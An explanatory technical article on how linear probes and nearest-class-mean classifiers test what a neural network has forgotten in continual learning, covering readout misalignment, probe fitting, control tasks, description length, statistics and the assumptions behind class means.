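# Linear probes and nearest-class-mean classifiers as tests of what a neural network has forgotten

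## Forgetting at the output and forgetting in the features

Linear probes and nearest-class-mean classifiers are simple classifiers that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations. In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another, and after training on new data it often gives wrong answers on the old. Training may have erased what the network had learned, or that information may remain in the activations without reaching the output. Researchers usually use these two classifiers to find out which has happened.

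### Backbone, features, head and logits

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The *backbone*, a stack of many layers, turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand. These numbers are the activations of the last hidden layer, and they are called the image's *features* or *representation*. The *head* is the final linear layer, with one weight vector for each class. In the notation of *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), φ(x) is the feature vector of an input x, and the head computes Wφ(x) + b, where W holds the weight vectors and b holds a constant for each class. Each entry of the result is a *logit*, the score of one class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

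*Output accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with its own head. The backbone maps each input to a point in a space, and the head divides that space with flat boundaries. Training normally adjusts the two together, which keeps the points and boundaries matched. Once the training data no longer include a class, training no longer keeps them matched for that class.

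### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a network that learned arithmetic. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen first taught the network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it made no mistakes, and then the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they had fallen to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the old sums right. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that modelled human recognition memory.

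Both studies measured forgetting at the output, counting an old item as forgotten if any output unit was not within 0.5 of the value the network had originally learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, suspected that this measure missed something. They rebuilt the arithmetic network with 16 sums in each set and saw the same collapse, with correct answers on the ones falling from 16 to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. Then they retrained the network on the ones, mixed with sums involving a three, which it had never seen. The network learned the ones faster, though it should have learned both sets at the same speed if the twos had erased the ones completely. A control network trained on both sets from the start showed no difference between them, so the ones were not simply easier. Three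 passes of retraining raised the share of correct answers on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%.

Hetherington and Seidenberg called this effect *savings*, after a measure the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used for human memory. French adds that later work found cases without savings, so forgetting is sometimes more complete. Large language models show a similar effect. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a different prompt can restore a capability that seemed lost, and that brief training on a few old examples can undo some of the forgetting. Fast relearning shows that some information survived in the weights, but it does not show whether the backbone or the head held it, because retraining changes both.

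### Readout misalignment

Output accuracy can fall to chance while the features stay as good as they were, as an example with two classes shows. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and has only two features, so each photograph is a point in a plane. The cats form a small round cloud centred on (2, 0), and the dogs form an identical cloud centred on (−2, 0). The head's weight vector is (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs, so the cat logit is the first coordinate and the dog logit is its negative. A photograph at the centre of the cat cloud gets logits of 2 and −2. The boundary is the vertical axis, and output accuracy is 100%.

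Now the network trains on an unrelated task, and the updates to the backbone happen to rotate all the cat and dog features by 90 degrees around the origin. The cats now lie around (0, 2) and the dogs around (0, −2). The centres are still 4 units apart, and the horizontal axis separates the two clouds perfectly. But the head still has its old weights. It computes both logits from the first coordinate, which now contains only random scatter around zero. Half of the cats and half of the dogs fall on the wrong side of the head's boundary, so output accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A 180-degree rotation would reduce it to 0%, even though the classes would still be perfectly separable.

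This is *readout misalignment*, in which the features have moved relative to the head, so output accuracy falls although the classes remain separable. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the lost accuracy it explains. They trained a small image network on ten groups of classes in turn and, after every stage, fitted new readouts for every group. Misalignment, the difference in accuracy between the new readouts and the original ones, accounted for most of the loss. A simple rotation like the one in the sketch explained only part of that difference. Undoing the best-fitting combination of rotation, shift and uniform scaling closed about half of it. The other half came from distortions in the arrangement of the classes, to which a new linear readout could still adapt.

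Lanzillotta and colleagues later found the same gap in larger networks, including pretrained ones. They call the loss that a new readout can recover *shallow* forgetting and the loss of separability itself *deep* forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for each in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They treat a layer's activations as a sum of directions, one for each concept the layer encodes. If a direction rotates but stays distinct from the others, realigning the readout recovers the loss. If it comes to overlap with other directions, or shrinks until they obscure it, no later layer can restore the lost information. In the cat and dog sketch, this would be equivalent to moving both clouds onto the same spot.

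### Ways to read the features again

To distinguish these cases, researchers freeze the backbone and replace or correct the head.

A *linear probe* is a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features with labelled data from the old task. Its accuracy on held-out test data is the *probe accuracy*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to monitor every layer of a network, and compared them to thermometers because they leave the network unchanged. Processing an image cannot add information about its label, so the last layer holds at most as much as the raw pixels. Yet in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error of their probes fell from 99% on the pixels to 31% near the output. A probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, not how much information the features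 contain.

The *nearest-class-mean* (NCM) classifier needs no training. It averages the feature vectors of some labelled examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. Earlier researchers had used the rule on fixed features. The continual-learning method *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks whose features change during training, because of the misalignment just described. The head's weight vectors are separate from the backbone, so they go out of date whenever the backbone changes. iCaRL recomputes the class means from a few stored examples, so they move with the features. Rebuffi and colleagues used this property to build a better classifier, but it also makes the rule useful as a test.

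*Recalibration* means correcting only the readout, whether by a small adjustment or by refitting the whole head. The smallest adjustment adds one constant to the logits of classes absent from recent training. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) covers networks that were trained further on only some of their classes. These networks still distinguished the absent classes from one another, sometimes better than before, but their logits for the recently trained classes were so high that they assigned most images of absent classes to those classes. Adding a suitable constant corrected many of these errors. This correction addresses only one kind of fault. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a large gap between probe and output performance even when every task used the same labels, so there were no absent classes whose logits could be raised.

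The table applies each readout to the cat and dog sketch, with equally many photographs of each class.

| Readout | Before the new training | After a 90-degree turn | After the clouds merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Original head with a logit offset | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| NCM with new class means | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The offset fails after the turn because it can only slide the vertical boundary left or right, so any gain in accuracy on cats comes with an equal loss on dogs.

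### Three questions about one score

People who report that a linear probe reaches 80% accuracy on an old task may have any of three questions in mind. They may be asking whether a classifier can use the network's features to tell the old classes apart, whether the network learned that separation from the old task, or whether the network uses it to produce its answers.

Only separability follows directly from the score, and only for the kind of classifier that produced it.

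A network's features can be useful for a task on which it never trained, so a comparison is needed to tell whether a probe's success on an old task comes from having trained on it. Alain and Bengio found that even in an untrained network with random weights, the layers reduced a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) trained one network on a sequence of 19 image tasks and another on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both on the omitted task. When that was the sixth task, the network that had trained on it led by 13 percentage points immediately afterwards. By the end of the sequence the lead was 1 point, about the size of the statistical error, so nearly all of the probe's remaining success could be reached without training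 on the task.

Anthes and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought it could not be the whole explanation. In their experiment, the accuracy of the fresh readouts jumped when the network trained on a task, and afterwards stayed above its level before that training. But that earlier level was measured before the network trained on any of the later tasks, which may also have added useful features. Hess and colleagues' control network trained on those later tasks too, so it is the better comparison.

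A probe does not show whether the network uses the information that the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, and that a good score establishes only a correlation between the features and the labels. He cites experiments in which probes could predict a property of sentences even though it had been constant in the network's training data, so the network did not need it for its task. The turned features in the sketch are an extreme case. The second coordinate separates cats from dogs perfectly, but its weight in the head is zero, so changing it would not alter any prediction.

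### Two mistakes

Confusing these questions leads to two opposite errors. One is to read a high score as retained knowledge. Hess and colleagues quote several studies that found high probe accuracy on old tasks and concluded that representations hardly forget. They found more forgetting when they accounted for how much the network had gained from each task. For example, a probe might score 70% before the network trains on a task, 80% just after, and 71% at the end. The network has then lost nine-tenths of the gain, even though the final score is still fairly high.

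The other mistake is to assume that a fall in accuracy means lost knowledge. Anthes and colleagues count any drop that persists after they refit the readout as true forgetting, and Lanzillotta and colleagues describe deep forgetting as irreversible. Both definitions assume that the readout can find whatever information remains. In the table, the head with a logit offset falls from 100% to 50% after the turn, though the features have lost no information. A linear probe can also miss information that is still there. If later training spread the cats into a ring around the dogs, a circle would separate the two but a straight line would not. The class means would also coincide, so the NCM classifier would do no better. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) distinguishes information that training has erased from information that is misaligned, less active or harder to decode.

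A drop in probe accuracy can also reflect a real loss of features that the network didn't learn from the old task. Suppose the probe separated cats from dogs largely by fur-texture features learned from another task. If later training removes those features, probe accuracy on cats and dogs drops, even though the network may have kept everything it learned from the cat and dog photographs.

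## Fitting a linear probe on old-task data

A linear probe's accuracy depends on the network's features and on how the researcher fits the probe, so a fair comparison of two checkpoints requires the same labelled images and equally careful tuning for both.

### The procedure

Suppose an old task has ten classes with 500 labelled training images each, and the backbone computes 512 features for each image. A researcher would usually fit the probe as follows.

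1. Freeze the backbone so that fitting the probe cannot change its weights, and switch it to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, the random zeroing of activations that many networks use during training.
2. Choose a layer. The last hidden layer is the usual choice, because the network's own head takes its input from there.
3. Run every labelled image through the backbone once and store its features. The backbone stays fixed, so the stored features serve for every later fit.
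4. Split the images into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of classes in each. The test images must also be new to the backbone, since a network often separates the images it trained on better than others.
5. Standardise the features. Subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both on the training images alone so that nothing about the test images leaks into the fit.
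6. Fit a softmax classifier with a penalty on large weights, once for each of a range of penalty strengths.
7. Keep the penalty strength with the highest validation accuracy, and if labelled images are scarce, refit on the training and validation images together.
8. Measure accuracy on the test images once, and report it.

The softmax classifier has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k. It gives class k the probability

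p(k | x) = exp(wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ(x) + bⱼ)

Fitting it means finding the weights and constants that minimise

J(W, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + ‖W‖² / (2Cn)

over the n training images, where yᵢ is the correct class of image xᵢ. The first term, the *cross-entropy*, is small when the probe gives the correct classes high probability. The second term is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2Cn, so a small C means a strong penalty. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, used this objective to compare 100 models on satellite and aerial images. It is the same one that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, minimises for logistic regression. The objective is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and any suitable one reaches the same lowest value if it runs for long enough.

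### How the choices move the score

Too strong a penalty keeps the weights too small for the probe to separate the classes, while too weak a penalty lets it fit chance patterns in the training images. Lehmann and colleagues varied C, the inverse of the penalty strength, from 10⁻⁷ to 10² for five models on five datasets, and test accuracy changed by 11.7 to 38.5 points. Leaving C at scikit-learn's default of 1 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and 7.8 in the worst case. The median best value was about 400 times higher for one model than for another. Later training can change the size of a network's features, so a value of C that works well at the first checkpoint may lower the probe's accuracy at the next. Repeating the search at every checkpoint avoids this problem. Lehmann and colleagues tried 40 values for each probe, and *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) tried 45,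 starting each fit from the previous solution to save time.

Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect to a strong penalty, because the weights start near zero and have little time to grow. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, traced large false effects to early stopping. They re-examined a report that further training on unlabelled brain recordings made networks' features much better for detecting epileptic seizures. They scored probes by ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a probe ranks a random seizure above a random non-seizure, so guessing scores 50. After ten passes through the data, probes on one dataset scored 9.2 points higher with the further training than without it. When both probes got up to 500 passes and the same search over 30 settings, the gain shrank to 1.7 points, which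 they could not distinguish from zero after allowing for overlap between their training sets. Both probes had scored poorly after the short fit, and better fitting alone raised the score of the network without the further training from 51.3 to 73.6.

The same mistake could look like forgetting. If later training shrinks the features, a probe trained for ten passes at a fixed learning rate will make less progress than before, though the classes may be just as separable. Differences in scale can be considerable. Johny and Sankoorikal found that features from a randomly initialised network were 3.5 to 11 times larger than those from the pretrained one. Standardising the features removes much of this problem, and running the optimiser to convergence removes most of the rest. Lehmann and colleagues fitted their probes with L-BFGS, which uses all the training images at every step and needs no search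 for a learning rate. In a comparison on five datasets, it reached a mean accuracy of 80.0%, against 79.7% for Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, and the whole search took 1.4 minutes instead of 72.5.

The choice of layer and whether dropout is on can matter just as much. For one of the two networks that Johny and Sankoorikal studied, the original code took features from a layer meant for reconstructing the input signal and left dropout on. Using the encoder's output with dropout off raised the probe's score from about 65 to 92, and the apparent benefit of further training fell from 8.7 points to 0.01. In a test of forgetting, a probe on the last hidden layer tests whether a new head could recover the old task. An earlier layer may still separate classes that the last layer no longer separates. In that case, a good score on the earlier layer means that the information survives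 in the network, but replacing the head would not recover it.

More labelled data usually raises the score, with the largest gains at the start. With 512 features, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 100 images perfectly, so the penalty and the most prominent directions in the features largely determine test accuracy. With 5,000 images, the probe can also find weak directions that separate the classes. Two checkpoints that score equally with 5,000 images may therefore differ with 100. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) compares training methods with several amounts of probe data. Plotting the score against the amount of data is more informative than reporting a single score.

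The last choice is which classes the probe can pick from. Gu and colleagues trained a network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. The same network and head classified 70.7% of test images correctly when choosing among all 100 classes, and 91.4% when choosing only among the ten in the image's own task. Limiting a probe to one task raises its score in the same way, and raises chance accuracy from 1% to 10%. A probe limited to one task tests whether the old classes are distinct from each other, while a probe over all classes seen so far also tests whether they are distinct from the newer ones. The score over all classes tends to fall during a sequence simply because the list of classes grows, so a comparison between checkpoints should keep the list fixed.

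### Refitted and carried-over probes

A researcher probing several checkpoints can fit a new probe at each one, or fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to the later checkpoints. A *refitted* probe measures whether the old classes are linearly separable in the current features. A *carried-over* probe also requires them to be separable in the same direction as before, so its accuracy falls when the features move, even if the classes are still linearly separable.

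Gu and colleagues give a short derivation that shows the difference. Let z′ be the features of an image at the earlier checkpoint and z its features at the later one. Suppose a direction w separated two old classes, so that w · z′ was above a threshold b for every image of the first class and below it for every image of the second. Suppose also that a matrix A maps the new features back to the old ones, z′ = Az. Then

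w · z′ = w · (Az) = (Aᵀw) · z

and the direction Aᵀw separates the classes in the new features with the same threshold. A refitted probe can find this direction. A carried-over probe still uses w and may fail completely.

In the earlier sketch with cats and dogs, the old direction was w = (1, 0), and later training rotated the features by 90 degrees. The matrix A rotates them back, and Aᵀw is (0, 1), which now separates the cat and dog clouds. The carried-over probe scores 50% and the refitted one scores 100%. If the clouds had merged, no matrix could map the new features back to the old ones, and refitting would not help.

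A carried-over probe therefore behaves much like the network's original head, and the gap between it and a refitted probe measures readout misalignment. To measure all of that misalignment, the researcher must keep the old means and standard deviations from step 5 as well as the old weights. Recomputing the means and standard deviations at the new checkpoint would undo any shift or stretch of individual features before they reached the probe. The same choice arises when researchers probe successive versions of a language model.

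### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned from the labels as much as how the network has arranged its features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on features from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they made a *control task* in which every distinct word had a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the categories are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

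| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the larger one was far better at memorising random labels. It has over a million weights, against about 46,000 for the linear probe, and its hidden units can divide the feature space into many small regions, each with its own label. A linear probe must sort all the words using 45 directions, one per category. That works well if the network has already grouped words by category, and much less well if the labels are arbitrary. The linear probe still got 71.2% of the random labels right, so a linear form alone does not prevent memorisation. Smaller hidden layers, fewer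 training sentences and a well-chosen weight penalty reliably helped to limit it, but dropout, then the most common way to restrain larger probes, did not.

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on two copies of the language model GPT-2, one trained and one with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the two results would match. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, and a larger probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%. Training had made individual words easier to recognise from the features, which helps a probe memorise their labels. Selectivity can therefore fall because a representation keeps words more distinct, even if it represents grammar just as well.

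Control scores matter for tests of forgetting because later training might change how easily a probe can memorise labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two language models through training and found that control scores changed very little compared with scores on the real tasks. For many tasks, the selectivity curve was nearly the real-task curve shifted up or down. Subtracting the control score then hardly affects the measured change. When control scores do change, a change in selectivity could come from either score, so it is better to report both than only their difference.

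Control tasks are also harder to design for images. They work on text because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. If each photograph gets its own random label, a probe can't use the training labels to predict those of new photographs, so its test accuracy stays at chance whatever its capacity. Belinkov raised a similar doubt about properties of whole sentences, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks because its training and test words never overlap. Control labels need to be tied to something that occurs in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. A probe might exploit position alone, so one of the paper's controls gave all activations at the same position the same random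 label. For old-task images, the equivalent might be a random label for each camera, patient or video with images in both sets.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. High selectivity rules out memorisation by the probe as an explanation for a good score, but it does not replace the comparison with a network that never trained on the old task.

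### Description length and mutual information

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more labels or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for these differences. In their setup, a sender knows the features and labels of a dataset, and a receiver knows only the features. The sender uses a probe to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions need few bits. The total number of bits, including those needed to convey the probe itself, is the *description length* of the labels.

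One version, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The other, the *online code*, avoids sending the weights and is easier to compute with an ordinary probe. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the data run out. The length is

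L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ pₛ(block s + 1)

where K is the number of classes, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pₛ is the probability that a probe trained on the first s blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

If 1,000 images come from ten equally common classes, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to send without a probe, and the whole set takes 3,322 bits. Suppose the sender uses blocks of 100, 400 and 500 images. At the first checkpoint, a probe trained on 100 images already reduces this to 1 bit per label, so the total is 332 + 400 + 500 = 1,232 bits. At a later checkpoint, a probe trained on 100 images does no better than chance, and only one trained on 500 needs just 1 bit per label, so the total rises to 332 + 1,329 + 500 = 2,161 bits. The old classes have become harder to learn from the features, even though the final probes may be equally accurate.

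Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a larger probe. On the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random categories than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. The online code was still longer for the random labels, at 302,000 bits against 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length never did. Description length also separated trained features from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On grammatical categories, a probe scored 97.8% with the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% with random weights in that layer, but the code was about 50% longer for the random version. Researchers were still using description-length probes in 2025, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

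Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the preference for simple probes altogether. If the aim is to find out how much information the features Z contain about the labels Y, the natural measure is their *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from knowing Z:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the features, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data cannot be lower than H(Y | Z), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information the features carry about the label. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits, the features carry at least 2.42 bits about the label. If a larger probe has a cross-entropy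 of 0.6 bits, they carry at least 2.72. The larger probe gives the better estimate, and on this view there is no reason to reject it for having "learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language.

As they point out, their argument implies that processing an input not only adds no information about the label but also loses none, as long as different inputs get different features. By this measure, a network's features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, whatever the network has learned. Likewise, a network would forget nothing about its old classes until it gave identical features to images of different classes, and even a network with random weights would usually give such images different features.

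A probe trained on limited data measures how easily information can be extracted from features, rather than how much they contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on features from the language model BERT and from fastText, which stores one fixed vector per word. BERT's features should contain at least as much information as the identity of the word, but the probes found more information about grammatical categories in BERT than in fastText in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering word identity from BERT's features with a finite training set, and they conclude that ease of extraction needs a proper definition. Voita and Titov's description length is one candidate, since it depends on how many labels a probe needs.

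A more practical reason to use a linear probe in tests of forgetting is that the network's own head is linear, so the probe shows whether a replacement head could restore the old task. If a larger probe succeeds where the linear one fails, the features contain information that no linear head could use.

### Sampling error of a difference

Probe accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test images. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies, measured on separate sets of images, has a standard error of 1.26 × √2, or about 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends about 3.5 points to either side, so a fall from 80% to 77% could easily be chance.

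Testing both checkpoints on the same 1,000 images gives a more precise answer. Some photographs are easy and others hard for every version of the network, and this variation cancels when the comparison is made image by image. Only the images on which the two probes differ in correctness affect the result. Suppose the later probe gets 70 images wrong that the earlier one got right, and gets 40 right that the earlier one got wrong. The fall is again 3 points, but its standard error is

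√(70 + 40 − (70 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000

or about 1.0 point, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this situation, asks how often 110 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 40. The answer is less than 1% of the time.

Two accuracies may differ even if their separate confidence intervals overlap, because those intervals ignore that both were measured on the same images. Lehmann and colleagues found that 95% intervals typically extended 3.0 points to either side on a dataset with 993 test images. They found overlap in 73% of comparisons between pairs of their ten best models, and warn that a paired difference can still be clear in such cases.

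Both calculations treat the fitted probes as fixed, but different training images would have produced different probes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured this effect in simulations of probes that test whether a language model has seen a benchmark before. When there was nothing to find, resampling only the test items gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, while refitting the probe for each resample kept the rate at 2%. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits five probes per network with different random seeds, but this captures only the optimiser's randomness, which has almost no effect on a fully converged linear probe. Including the error from the training images requires drawing new training sets and refitting both probes on each. The result still applies to only one trained network, so a claim about how much forgetting a training method causes requires several networks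 trained from different starting weights.

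## Computing nearest-class-mean accuracy

An NCM classifier avoids most of the choices involved in fitting a probe. But it assumes more about how the features are arranged, and its accuracy can fall even when the old classes are as separable as before.

### The rule

For each class k, the researcher averages the features of nₖ labelled images of that class:

μₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)

A new image x then gets the class whose mean is nearest:

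ŷ(x) = argminₖ ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖

NCM accuracy is the share of held-out test images that this rule classifies correctly. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖φ(x) − μₖ‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² − 2 μₖ · φ(x) + ‖μₖ‖²

The squared distance from φ(x) to the class mean μₖ is ‖φ(x)‖² − 2μₖ · φ(x) + ‖μₖ‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest value of μₖ · φ(x) − ½‖μₖ‖². This is a linear classifier with weight vector μₖ and bias −½‖μₖ‖² for class k, so the best linear classifier is at least as accurate as NCM on the same features. If a linear probe scores clearly lower than NCM, the probe was trained on too few labels or was fit poorly.

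### Choosing images for the means

Researchers usually compute the class means from the old task's training images and measure accuracy on that task's test images. Each image used to compute a mean pulls that mean towards itself, so testing on the same images inflates the accuracy, especially when there are only a few per class.

Each class mean should be computed from the same number of images. Random error in a mean increases its expected squared distance from new images, and this error is larger when the mean is computed from fewer images. If each of D features varies within a class with variance σ², averaging n images adds Dσ²/n to the expected squared distance. With 512 features and a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds 0.26 for 20 images and 0.01 for 500. If two class means are 1 apart, a typical image is closer to its own mean by 1 in squared distance, so the difference of 0.25 biases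 NCM towards the class with 500 images by a quarter of that margin. Continual-learning methods that keep a few old images and all the new ones create this imbalance.

### Recomputing the means at each checkpoint

When later training moves the features, the old means no longer mark the centres of the classes. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, define the drift of class k during task t as the difference between its means after and before that training:

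Δₖ = μₖ(t) − μₖ(t − 1)

The longer this vector is, the more biased the predictions are towards recent classes, whose means are still up to date. An NCM classifier with stale means has the same weakness as a carried-over probe.

In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) measured how much stale means lower NCM accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and tracked NCM accuracy on the earliest tasks. With stale means, accuracy fell far below that of a network trained on all the classes together. Recomputing the means from the old training images closed most of the gap, both for a method that trains with labels and for one that doesn't. They conclude that very little real forgetting had occurred. However, they did not compare the network with one that had never trained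 on the old classes, so their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that those classes were still separable.

Many continual-learning methods are not allowed to store old images, so they have to estimate how the old class means have drifted. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) estimates this drift from the movement of new-task images whose features lie near the old mean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues later showed that this works if the features shift, but gives wrong estimates if they rotate or change scale. They instead learned a linear map from old features to new ones. A researcher testing for forgetting normally has the old images and can recompute the means exactly.

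### Normalising feature length

Some researchers divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, so that only its direction counts. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) tested this on small tasks with five classes that the network had never seen. With a ResNet-18 and one labelled image per class, NCM accuracy was 56.1% on the raw features and 60.2% after normalisation. *Centring* the features before normalising them, by subtracting the average feature vector, raised it to 62.9%. With five labelled images per class, the three scores were much closer, at 78.6%, 79.9% and 80.0%.

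*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (Hou and Sato, 2021) explains both the gain from normalisation and why it shrinks with more labelled images. Training with cross-entropy tends to stretch each class along the direction of its mean, so images of the same class have features of very different lengths. With only one labelled image, the estimated mean may be far too long or too short. Averaging more images reduces this error, and the corresponding term in the paper's upper bound on the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of labelled images. Normalisation probably matters less in tests of forgetting, which often have hundreds of images per class.

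Normalisation can also remove useful information. If two classes have means at (1, 0) and (3, 0), dividing by length moves both to (1, 0). Centring on (2, 0) first would keep them apart, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Researchers should use the same version at every checkpoint and recompute the centre each time.

The average of normalised vectors usually has a length below 1, and it is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions. Normalising the class means again makes the nearest mean the one with the highest *cosine similarity*, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Without this step, the term ½‖μₖ‖² differs between classes, which can change the predicted class.

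### What the rule assumes

NCM is the best possible rule when the classes are equally common and each consists of its mean plus Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction. Such noise is called *isotropic*, and it makes every class a round cloud of the same size. If its variance is σ² and class k makes up a share πₖ of the images, Bayes' rule gives

log p(k | x) = log πₖ − ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

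With equal shares, the most probable class is the one with the nearest mean.

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) relaxes the assumption of round clouds. It still assumes that all classes have the same shape, but allows that shape to be long, flat or tilted. A covariance matrix Σ describes the shape, and LDA estimates it from how images deviate from their own class means. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2025), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, give the score of class k, when classes are equally common, as

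φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μₖ − ½ μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ μₖ

Setting Σ to σ² times the identity matrix turns this back into NCM. In general, LDA picks the class with the smallest squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

(φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

which measures distance in each direction relative to the noise in that direction. A gap of 1 counts for a lot where images of the same class barely differ, and for little where they vary widely.

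Momeni and colleagues applied both rules to the same frozen features from BART, a language model, on four datasets of short texts. NCM, using cosine similarity, scored between 71.1% and 83.6%, and LDA scored between 86.4% and 93.7%. The largest difference was on a set of banking enquiries with 77 classes, where NCM scored 71.1% and LDA 89.1%. LDA's higher accuracy shows that the features contained information that NCM did not use.

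LDA needs more data because it must estimate the covariance matrix Σ. With 512 features, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted when there are too few images. *RanDumb* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by shrinking the estimated matrix towards a simpler one and adding a small multiple of the identity. The size of that multiple needs tuning, much like a probe's penalty, and the covariance must be recomputed at each checkpoint along with the means.

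### A fall in NCM accuracy with no loss of information

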